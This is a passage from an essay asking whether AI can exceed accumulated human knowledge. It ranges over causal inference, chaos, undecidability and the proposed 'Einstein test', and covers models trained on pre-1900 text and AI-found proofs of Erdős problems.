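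The remaining issue is how much weight each theory should start with. A commenter argued that general relativity might be the simpler theory, and that Newton's seems simpler mainly because of how people learn physics. titotal eventually agreed that this was defensible for somebody with Einstein's evidence, but not for somebody with three pictures. A theory's length when written as a program also depends on the programming language. Einstein's theory would be short in a language with built-in tools for curved geometry, but choosing that language isn't a discovery about the world.

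Yudkowsky is probably right that a superintelligence would have general relativity among its hypotheses, and titotal is right that the video would give it no reason to rank the theory higher. The example matters less than either side's rhetoric suggests for a system trained on the human record, because that record contains Cavendish's result and centuries of telescope observations. The system would start with measurements that people had designed to distinguish between the theories.

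### The same data from different causes

Better instruments can deal with the breeze. But even with perfect instruments and unlimited data, observers can't answer some questions without intervening in what they observe.

Suppose half of the patients at a clinic have both a certain gut bacterium and inflamed joints, and the other half have neither. Let $X$ be 1 if a patient has the bacterium, $Y$ be 1 if the joints are inflamed, and $U$ be a coin flip that represents all unknown influences. Perhaps the bacterium causes the inflammation:

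$$X := U, \qquad Y := X.$$

Or perhaps the inflammation allows the bacterium to grow:

$$Y := U, \qquad X := Y.$$

Both models predict exactly the same records, so a million more patients would make no difference. An antibiotic that kills the bacterium, and does nothing else, would settle the matter. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(X=0)$ means that somebody forces $X$ to be 0. The first model then gives

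$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0)) = 0,$$

because everybody's joints recover. The second gives 1/2, because the inflammation never depended on the bacterium. A doctor who treated ten infected patients would have an answer.

Experiments can settle some causal questions that no amount of observation can. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) studies systems in which one variable is a coin flip and every other variable copies it, either directly or through a chain of other variables. An observer sees all ones half the time and all zeros otherwise, regardless of which variable copies which. The number of causal structures that fit these observations grows very quickly with the number of variables, and with ten variables there are a billion. If an experimenter forces one variable to 0, every variable downstream of it also becomes 0, while the rest keep flipping between 0 and 1. Doing this to each of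 the ten variables in turn reveals the whole structure.

The problem extends beyond these artificially neat examples. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns three kinds of question: what an observer will see, what will happen if somebody intervenes, and what would have happened to the same individual if things had gone differently. For almost every causal model, answers to one kind of question do not determine all the answers to the next. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains that "almost every" means the exceptions have measure zero, so a model chosen at random has zero probability of being one. For the step from observing to intervening, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that there are no exceptions unless the researcher makes assumptions.

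Scientists often make good assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that learning about interventions always requires more assumptions than learning about correlations. At the clinic, a clever reader might notice that the water in one town contains a mineral that kills the bacterium. If the mineral affects joints in no other way, comparing that town with its neighbours is almost as good as a trial. Finding this comparison takes thought but no new data. However, the clinic's records can't prove that the mineral has no other effect, so the answer is only as reliable as that assumption.

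Researchers can automate part of the reasoning. Bareinboim (2025) describes an inference engine that checks whether a set of assumptions and the available data determine the answer to a question. A superintelligence could do this for every causal question in medicine, which would probably turn up many answers that nobody had noticed. It would also show which questions needed an experiment.

Emadi suggests that results like these help explain why language models reason unevenly about causes, since learning to predict observations doesn't necessarily teach a model what interventions do. That is true of training on observations alone, but the human record also contains reports of trials, repairs and accidents. If a paper reports that the antibiotic cured the patients' joints, a model can learn from it which way the causation runs. The theorem limits what a reader can learn about interventions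 that nobody has tried and that no accepted assumption connects to interventions people have tried.

Some questions remain open even after a perfect trial. Suppose half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those given a placebo. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and stop everyone else from recovering. Repeating the trial can't distinguish these cases, because no patient both takes the drug and doesn't take it. Emadi proves that such questions can remain open even when the experimenter knows the results of setting any combination of the variables to any values. Doctors would have to find something else to measure, such as a gene that predicts who benefits.

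### When the laws are known

A reasoner who knows the laws and causes of a system exactly may still be unable to predict it. AI Impacts relies mainly on chaos theory for its claim that some tasks have a low ceiling. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every $T$ days, starts at $\delta$ and makes the forecast useless when it reaches $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for

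$$t = T \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

days. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely then adds $2 \times \log_2 1000$, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurements about $10^{55}$ times as precise, which no instrument made of atoms could deliver.

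Two days is a round number for the calculation, but AI Impacts notes that real weather simulations do worse than simple climate averages after about ten days. More thinking could improve the forecast somewhat by estimating today's weather more accurately from the existing measurements, but how far ahead the forecast is useful would still grow only logarithmically with the accuracy of that estimate.

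*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a simpler case. A ball bounces between three round disks with a radius of 2 centimetres, standing 5 centimetres apart, without friction. Because the disks are curved, a small error in where the ball hits becomes a larger error in its direction, and the error in its position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An initial error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, becomes

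$$10^{-10} \times 5^{12} \approx 0.024 \text{ metres}$$

after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anybody from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Twice as much intelligence, or a million times as much, won't predict the twentieth bounce.

A chaotic system can still be predictable in some ways. Nobody can know whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular day next spring, but the records show how often it rains there in spring. A superintelligence might be much better than people at finding such statistics. AI Impacts says even these statistics can fail in systems whose long-run behaviour changes unpredictably.

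### Computations with no shortcut

Precise measurement isn't always enough either. Anyone can copy a starting row for the cellular automaton rule 30 without error, but the transformers that Finzi and colleagues trained made no progress at predicting how it would evolve. Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that the only way to find out what such a system will do is to work through every step. He concludes that AI will never be able to solve all of science.

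Wolfram tested the idea by training a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of another cellular automaton. The network predicted the simple patterns well but usually got the details of the complicated ones wrong. This is weak evidence about larger systems, and Wolfram accepts that longer training might have improved the results. His general argument depends instead on an unproved conjecture about nature: that nearly all complicated processes, including brains and AI systems, are equally sophisticated as computations, so none can systematically predict another's result before that process reaches it.

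Irreducibility also leaves room for a great deal of science. Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that we can predict with little effort. For example, anyone who knows the speed of a glider in the Game of Life can work out where it will be after 1,000 steps if nothing gets in its way. Scientists have mostly worked in such pockets, and Wolfram expects AI to help find more. Outside these pockets, a fast computer can still simulate a system step by step. For a cellular automaton this just takes time, but no computer could simulate every atom in a human body faster than the real process happens.

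Undecidability is a stricter limit. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program $H$ existed, somebody could write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own code, then runs forever if $H$ predicts that $D$ will stop and stops if $H$ predicts that $D$ will run forever. $H$ would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Many other problems are also undecidable, such as determining whether a starting pattern in the Game of Life will ever die out.

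The theorem rules out a single method that works for every case, but it doesn't rule out solving any particular case. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes will stop only if such a number exists. A mathematician may find out whether it stops through a proof that works for this program and hardly any other. The theorem applies to human mathematicians too, so it gives no reason to expect machines to be limited to the cases people can solve.

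Undecidability does affect Solomonoff induction, Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning. It has to keep the programs that match the data, but some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and no method can identify all the programs that never print anything. A real machine can therefore only approximate Solomonoff induction. Yudkowsky says the standard assumes infinite computing power, and he would bet that not even a superintelligence will come close to it.

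### Steering instead of predicting

People cope with chaotic weather by building roofs, without needing to know which day it will rain. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that if planning required predicting chaotic systems, people couldn't plan either. To show that chaos puts a ceiling just above human ability, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. According to the post, there is no good reason to believe they have, and the steady progress of science suggests they haven't.

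A system that nobody can predict may still be easy to control. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the chaotic part of the table. They don't calculate 12 bounces ahead. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* mentions this, and a commenter argues at length that the admission defeats the post's claim about skill. The commenter's other examples include the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, which would escape within milliseconds without constant correction by fast, fairly simple controllers. AlphaGo Zero also won at Go without being the best predictor of human moves.

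The pinball calculation shows why frequent correction works so well. If a player knows the ball's position to within 0.1 millimetres, the error grows to over 6 centimetres after four bounces, three times the radius of a disk. But if the player can measure the ball after each bounce and nudge it back to within 0.1 millimetres of the intended path, they only have to predict one bounce at a time. The error then never exceeds half a millimetre, and the game can go on indefinitely.

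A tiny push to a chaotic system can have a huge effect later, so some commenters on the AI Impacts essay described such systems as unusually steerable. But choosing the right push requires the same knowledge as a forecast. Preventing a storm next spring by disturbing the air today would require knowing today's atmosphere with impossible precision. Pushing the storm a few hours before it arrived would require much less knowledge but much more energy.

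Steering therefore weakens the argument from chaos mainly for a system that can act, rather than one that can only think, because each correction needs a new measurement and some way to touch the ball. A pinball player who closes their eyes loses track of the ball within four bounces, however well they understand the table. Another commenter pointed out that control of a chaotic system lasts only as long as contact with it, and that other agents with faster reactions can cancel the effect of a push.

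## Whether a machine can invent a new concept

Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to consider general relativity while watching an apple fall. The theory is also the main example in a debate about whether machines can invent new concepts. Einstein completed it in 1915, when physicists knew of hardly any observations that Newton's theory of gravity couldn't explain. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues from this that a language model could not have developed general relativity.

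### Almost no contrary data

Zahavy says language models are good at induction, but induction needs data, and in 1907 the data gave little reason to replace Newton's theory. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit. Its closest point to the Sun shifts about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, according to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026). Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the extra shift is less than a ten-millionth of the angle the planet covers.

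Astronomers attributed the irregularities in Mercury's orbit to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, just as they had correctly attributed those in Uranus's orbit to Neptune. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Zahavy thinks it might have added Vulcan too, since curved space and time make the theory more complicated before they make it simpler.

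Deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because Einstein's premises were new. Zahavy concludes that the theory required abduction, Peirce's term for forming a new hypothesis. Peirce's scheme doesn't specify where the hypothesis comes from, but Zahavy argues that Einstein found his by imagining the physical experience of falling. A language model has only read about falling, so Zahavy calls it "structurally incapable" of forming the hypothesis the same way.

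Contrary data don't always lead to a new concept. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, and found nothing. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to cancel the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, did without the ether and changed the concept of time instead.

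### From a falling man to the field equations

Special relativity covers only observers who move at constant velocity. In 1907, while writing a review of the theory, Einstein started looking for a version that included acceleration. He then realized that a man falling off a roof doesn't feel gravity, which he called the happiest thought of his life.

If a physicist in a closed box accelerating upwards through empty space lets go of several objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. Objects on Earth do too, but in Newton's theory this is only because the mass that resists a push happens to equal the mass that gravity pulls on. Einstein proposed the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent within a small region, so the two masses are not equal by coincidence.

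The principle has consequences that nobody had observed. If a beam of light crosses the accelerating box, the floor rises while the light is on its way, so the beam hits the far wall slightly lower down. Gravity must therefore bend light as well. In a box three metres wide, accelerating as fast as objects fall on Earth, the beam would drop by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9.8 \times (10^{-8})^2 \approx 5 \times 10^{-16} \text{ metres},$$

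which is less than the radius of a proton. Einstein could not have learned this from experience.

By 1912 Einstein had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, in which gravity bends light and slows clocks. To extend it he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, so he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. Grossmann identified the right tool, the Riemann tensor, which is a set of numbers that describes how a space curves at each point. Grossmann also derived from it a quantity nearly identical to the one in the finished theory.

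But the new theory also had to reproduce Newton's law wherever gravity is weak and unchanging, and Grossmann concluded that this tensor didn't. His geometry was sound, but he and Einstein had made a wrong assumption about such fields. They set the tensor aside, and in 1913 they published ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning.

Einstein spent two years trying to justify those equations. By the summer of 1915 he knew that they gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and couldn't account for rotation. He had also found a flaw in his argument that no other equations were possible. That November he submitted four papers in four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth contained the final equations:

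$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2} g_{ik} R = -\kappa T_{ik}.$$

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes the matter and energy there, and $\kappa$ is a constant.

### Cannot, or have not?

Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It might also have found the mistake of 1913 by systematically dropping assumptions and checking what followed. Zahavy lists seven requirements the theory had to meet, which makes only 128 possible combinations, though checking even one could take a lot of work. He also accepts that an AI system could notice contradictions between existing theories, such as the one between Newton's absolute time and a constant speed of light. But he denies that the system could have come up with the equivalence principle.

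Zahavy's claim that there was no error to learn from is true of predictions but misleading about evidence. Newton's theory fitted the fact that everything falls at the same rate but didn't explain it. That coincidence had been in print for centuries, and Einstein's "happiest thought" explained it. A reasoner that looks for coincidences could have worked on it even with prediction errors near zero. Mercury also mattered more than Zahavy suggests, because Einstein gave up his 1913 equations partly because they got its orbit wrong.

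The argument about bodily experience is weaker still. Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. This is decent evidence about how Einstein thought, but it can't show that nobody could reach the same idea another way. All the facts about falling that Einstein used can be stated in a few sentences, and Zahavy reports no experiment in which a model fails for lack of a body.

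Zahavy's remedy is to let an AI system act in a simulated world, where it could, for instance, cut a lift's cable to see what happens. He mentions Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates such worlds, as a step towards this. So his argument is about models trained on text, and he thinks other machines might make the jump.

A simulator might not have helped with this idea, though. If it followed nineteenth-century physics, in which gravity doesn't affect light, it would show a beam curving in an accelerating box but going straight across a box standing on Earth. That result would count as evidence against Einstein. He had to trust the principle beyond what any experience, real or simulated, could support.

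The argument therefore doesn't establish that language models cannot invent concepts. There is better evidence that they have not invented any, at least in physics. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They list AI contributions of the first two kinds, such as predictions of how proteins fold and a formula for the concentration of dark matter. As of July 2026, they knew of none of the third kind, which includes calculus and general relativity.

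They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which new ideas deserve years of work, not to a lack of creativity. They think new ideas are easy to come up with, and they cite an unconventional move by AlphaGo and recent mathematical results as cases where AI systems made choices that went beyond prior knowledge. Good physicists judge ideas partly by a gut feeling that they rarely write down, so the human record contains little for a model to learn this judgment from.

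Other physicists make a similar distinction. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem. He and his colleagues re-examined 250 benchmark answers that graders had marked wrong and found that only 12 were real physics errors by the AI model. But Sous describes building a model of something confusing as "very artistic", and says it is not yet clear whether AI can run research from start to finish. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that the physicist Suvrat Raju thinks current AI models lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth studying.

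### Good students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, compared current models to good students in his essay *The Einstein AI Model* (2025). He writes that he was a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, but was then shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He had trouble inventing anything that wasn't already in a book, and even more trouble questioning what he had learned.

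Shalyt and colleagues explain how training could produce the same weakness. Predicting the next word and then learning from human ratings both push a model towards what most people would find plausible. But a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first, so somebody has to keep pursuing it despite their doubts. Einstein worked on relativity for about a decade, and the discoverers of the cuprate superconductors went against prevailing expectations for years. The voting that allowed a chess model to outplay weak players would also work against an idea that only one physicist holds.

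This is a fair criticism of how developers train models now, but they could train them differently. Shalyt and colleagues suggest building systems that take positions against the consensus and keep collecting evidence for or against them. Ian Leslie adds in his newsletter, The Ruffian, that great scientists often had deep convictions that directed their search. Kepler believed that the Sun must be central, and Michael Faraday's Christian faith led him to expect a unity among the forces of nature. Many scientists with equally strong convictions presumably found nothing. A developer could run thousands of copies of a model, each with a different conviction, but nearly all of them would fail, and somebody would still have to recognise which one was right.

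Some evidence suggests that models also struggle with simpler kinds of abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts they can do the ordinary kind, in which a doctor matches symptoms to a known disease. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, tested an intermediate kind. They gave models a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for describing computations), and a second version in which they might have changed some rules. The models often noticed a change but struggled to identify which rules were responsible. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some. Letting them reason for longer helped only modestly, though the researchers call that finding preliminary.

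These models are evidently better at noticing that a theory fails than at finding a replacement, which fits Zahavy's view. But they did sometimes find the changes, so the test shows a weakness, not an inability. The researchers could also write down the test's rules in advance, whereas Einstein had to find a principle that nobody had stated.

### The Einstein test

An experiment could do more to settle whether a machine can invent a new concept than further argument about how Einstein thought. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. This has become known as the Einstein test.

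A training cutoff of 1911 doesn't suit Zahavy's question well, because Einstein had the equivalence principle in 1907 and included it in his review. A system trained on everything up to 1911 could read about it, so the test would mostly cover the part of the work that Zahavy thinks a machine could already do. A 1906 cutoff would include special relativity but not the equivalence principle.

A more elaborate version of the test uses several discoveries, and the system's developers don't know in advance which ones. A committee of experts chooses a discovery and collects everything known before it. Other experts check that the system has had no access to later knowledge, then present the system with the unsolved problems of the time. The system can also ask for experiments. If scientists of the period could have done the experiment, a human team supplies the result. If not, the system can design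 its own, and the team must get it carried out. To pass, the system must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

Allowing new experiments makes this version a fairer test, because scientists also run experiments, but it tests a different claim. A system that passed would show that machines can do science, but not how much they can get from the old record alone. To test that, a system would have to use only the old record to discover a theory that nobody had written down.

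Elon Musk objected that Hassabis had set the bar too high. According to NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Musk thinks passing would be a sign of superintelligence, since Einstein was an extreme exception among humans. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test, so failing it would be little evidence of how a machine compares with ordinary scientists.

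### Models trained on old books

Some developers have started to build models that could take such a test. Michael Hla trained a model with about 3.3 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens of text, nominally all from before 1900. According to his page for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he then trained it further on physics texts and used reinforcement learning to train it to work out why nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain certain observations. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal in a way that the wave theory of light doesn't predict.

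That version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and he describes a later version as better. It would be hard to call this discovery, even with a perfect score. The exercises specify which observations matter and state that the model's physics can't account for them, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out both.

The standard 22-billion-token model was also trained on some later text, as Hla notes on the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so he trained a stricter version. He also built *GPT-1905*, which has the same number of parameters but was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Its training texts include Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but stop just before special relativity, so it would have to invent special relativity first to reach general relativity.

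A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it as the largest such model they know of. Einstein completed general relativity 15 years before that cutoff, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's version of the test. The developers suggest testing it on later advances, such as the helicopter, photocopying and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they don't report testing it on any of them.

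Researchers tested whether talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, could learn to program, which none of that text teaches. They showed it a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave it 100 tries at each new problem. It did far worse than a model with the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best one, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but inventing the computer would take far more.

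Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Events after 1930 were more surprising, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the effect levelled off. This shows that the cutoff makes a difference, but a low surprise score doesn't mean the model could have predicted the event.

### What a pass or a failure would show

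A model could pass the Einstein test because the answer had leaked into its training text. Old books often have modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Levine and colleagues used a filter to remove such material, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If only one token in 100,000 came from later text, talkie would have been trained on 2.6 million such tokens, about as much as 20 long books, and a few pages on relativity would be enough to spoil the test.

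Later knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, its developers used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers. This training left an earlier version writing in lists, like a modern website. A judge trained on modern physics could similarly shape a model's theories by giving higher marks to those that sound closer to the truth.

A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because these models are weak at nearly everything. Much of the old text also comes from poor machine scans. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on standard scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. They think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In April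 2026 they were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. Both would be far less capable than the best current systems, which learned partly from modern text that contains the answer.

A test question can give too much away. In 1906 physicists had many unsolved problems, and hardly any of them thought that objects falling at the same rate was one. A tester who asks a model to explain it has already chosen the problem, which Shalyt and colleagues consider the hardest part of the work.

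Graders can be too generous as well. Suppose a model writes that a falling man would not notice his own weight. A grader who knows the history might credit it with the equivalence principle, although Newton's theory implies the same thing. It would be much more impressive if the model then concluded, without a hint, that gravity bends light.

Other designs avoid some of these problems. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, so that researchers can test modern models. A model might still recognise the discovery. Shalyt and colleagues suggest inventing artificial worlds with hidden laws, which no model can have read about, and asking models for a simple theory of each. This looks like the best option for testing the strongest systems, and Steiglechner's altered formal systems are a small version of it. But the designers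 have to think of the laws, so they may never include one that requires a concept new to humans.

Testing a model on an unsolved problem avoids leakage, but leaves no known answer to check the result against. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), he worked on it extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and used about 400 million tokens. The proposal reportedly gives finite answers where such calculations normally produce infinities, and it reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems introduced by the AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the proposal a publicity stunt.

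Even if the mathematics holds up, it will be hard to tell how many of the ideas came from the model. Agreement with known physics would not show that the theory is true, either. General relativity began by explaining an orbit that astronomers had already measured. According to Science 2.0, physicists also wanted it to predict something not yet measured, and in 1919 observers of a solar eclipse tested its prediction that the Sun bends starlight by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives.

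## What AI has discovered in mathematics

Mathematics is the cleanest test of whether intelligence is bounded by accumulated human knowledge. Proving a theorem takes no experiments or observations, whereas testing a theory of gravity may mean waiting for an eclipse. A program such as Lean can check every step of a fully written-out proof, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. And if a problem is open, there is no human proof to imitate.

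The axioms already imply every provable theorem, so the test works only if "contains" means that someone has written the result down. A proof can show that a machine found something new in this sense, but only if nobody had already written it down.

### Ten problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website and marks which ones are open. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers by searching the existing literature, and Weil deleted his post.

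Finding those papers was useful, much like finding a forgotten case report that describes a cure. But it added nothing to the human record, so it is consistent with the record claim.

*The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argues that most claims of discovery by language models can't be tested properly. Outsiders can't search the training data, which might contain the "new" result in other words or another language. Developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the work. Without the full transcripts, nobody can tell how much of the idea came from the person writing the prompts. Companies rarely report failures, so readers can't tell whether ten announced successes came from ten attempts or 1,000.

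Mossel wants developers to publish the training method, the data, the model and every transcript. This is reasonable for a claim about how well a model reasons, but stricter than necessary for a theorem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. Searching the training data for an existing solution is also less necessary when the problem is famous, because specialists who had worked on it for decades would probably have noticed a published solution. A solution to an obscure problem can easily go unnoticed. For any claimed discovery, it still matters whether the result was new, who checked it, what people contributed and how many attempts failed.

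### How the systems search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. A person supplies a working program and a way to score its results automatically. A language model proposes changes to the code, the scoring program tests each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best ones as starting points for more changes. Most changes make the program worse, but testing them takes little compute. Progress builds up in the saved programs, whereas reinforcement learning would adjust the language model itself.

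One of AlphaEvolve's results is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Mossel includes AlphaEvolve among the reports that fall short of his standards, but anybody can confirm this result by multiplying out the formulas.

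This kind of search needs an answer that a computer can score. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that most open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement. In the system they use, a model has to prove or disprove a statement written in Lean. It writes part of a proof, runs Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. It can also do calculations and consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program, Comparator, then checks the finished proof and rejects it if it adds its own axioms, redefines a term in the problem or proves a statement that merely resembles the problem.

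No checker can verify that a Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a similar system on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, those nine results unambiguously settled only four problems. One problem concerned the "density" of a set, but Erdős did not specify which definition of density he meant. The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

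Writing a proof in Lean can also be far more work than finding it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was longer mainly because it had to include a full proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

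### A test that counts the failures

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that hardly anyone had gathered evidence about AI mathematics under controlled conditions. FrontierMath Erdős is an attempt to do so. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each hard and interesting enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

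Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it resolved five conjectures at least once. These attempts cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and all of them failed, so a company that published only the five solutions would have given a very different impression of its success rate.

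One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second set's largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of $n$ such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Mathematicians had found sets for which the fraction was about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if the set is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

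Another question was how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of $n$ numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that there are at least a constant multiple of $\log n$, and Astra raised this lower bound to a constant multiple of $\sqrt n$. For a million numbers, $\log n$ is about 14 and $\sqrt n$ is 1,000, before the constants are applied. Astra succeeded in all four attempts, and its proofs appear to use three distinct arguments. If it had memorised a solution from an overlooked paper, it would probably have given the same argument each time.

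Bloom estimated that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a large OpenAI release.

### Old methods, new proof

Astra's proof of the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture is short enough to show roughly which ideas were old and which were new. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops, such as a path or a star. According to the conjecture, a graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ lines contains every tree with $k$ points.

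The number can't be lower for trees with four points. Three separate triangles have 9 points and 9 lines, which is exactly $(4-2) \times 9/2$, but they contain no tree with four points because each triangle has only three. Any tenth line joins two of the triangles, and the graph then contains both the path and the star with four points.

Astra's proof counts the same arrangements in two ways. Put all the points in some order, and mark one that has a line to the first point. In a graph with $m$ lines, there are $2m(n-1)!$ ways to do this, because either end of a line can come first and the other $n-1$ points can follow in any order. An induction on the tree then shows that for any tree $T$ with $k$ points,

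$$2m(n-1)! \le C(T) + (k-2)\,n!,$$

where $C(T)$ is the number of arrangements in which the points up to the marked one contain a copy of $T$ rooted at the first point. If the graph contains no copy of $T$, then $C(T)$ is zero, and the inequality simplifies to

$$m \le \frac{(k-2)n}{2}.$$

A graph with more lines must therefore contain $T$.

Induction and counting in two ways are standard techniques. Mathematicians had already proved many special cases of the conjecture, and could prove a weaker version, which requires twice as many lines, by an easy induction. The choice of what to count and the inequality that makes the induction work seem to be new. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". His account is an informal first reading, so somebody may still find a forerunner in an older paper. But specialists had the techniques for over 60 years and did not find this combination.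 Astra found it in only one of three attempts.

Some of the solutions are harder to trace. Bloom thinks Astra's proof about how fast certain graphs can grow is the hardest of the five, and he expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to the large existing literature.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

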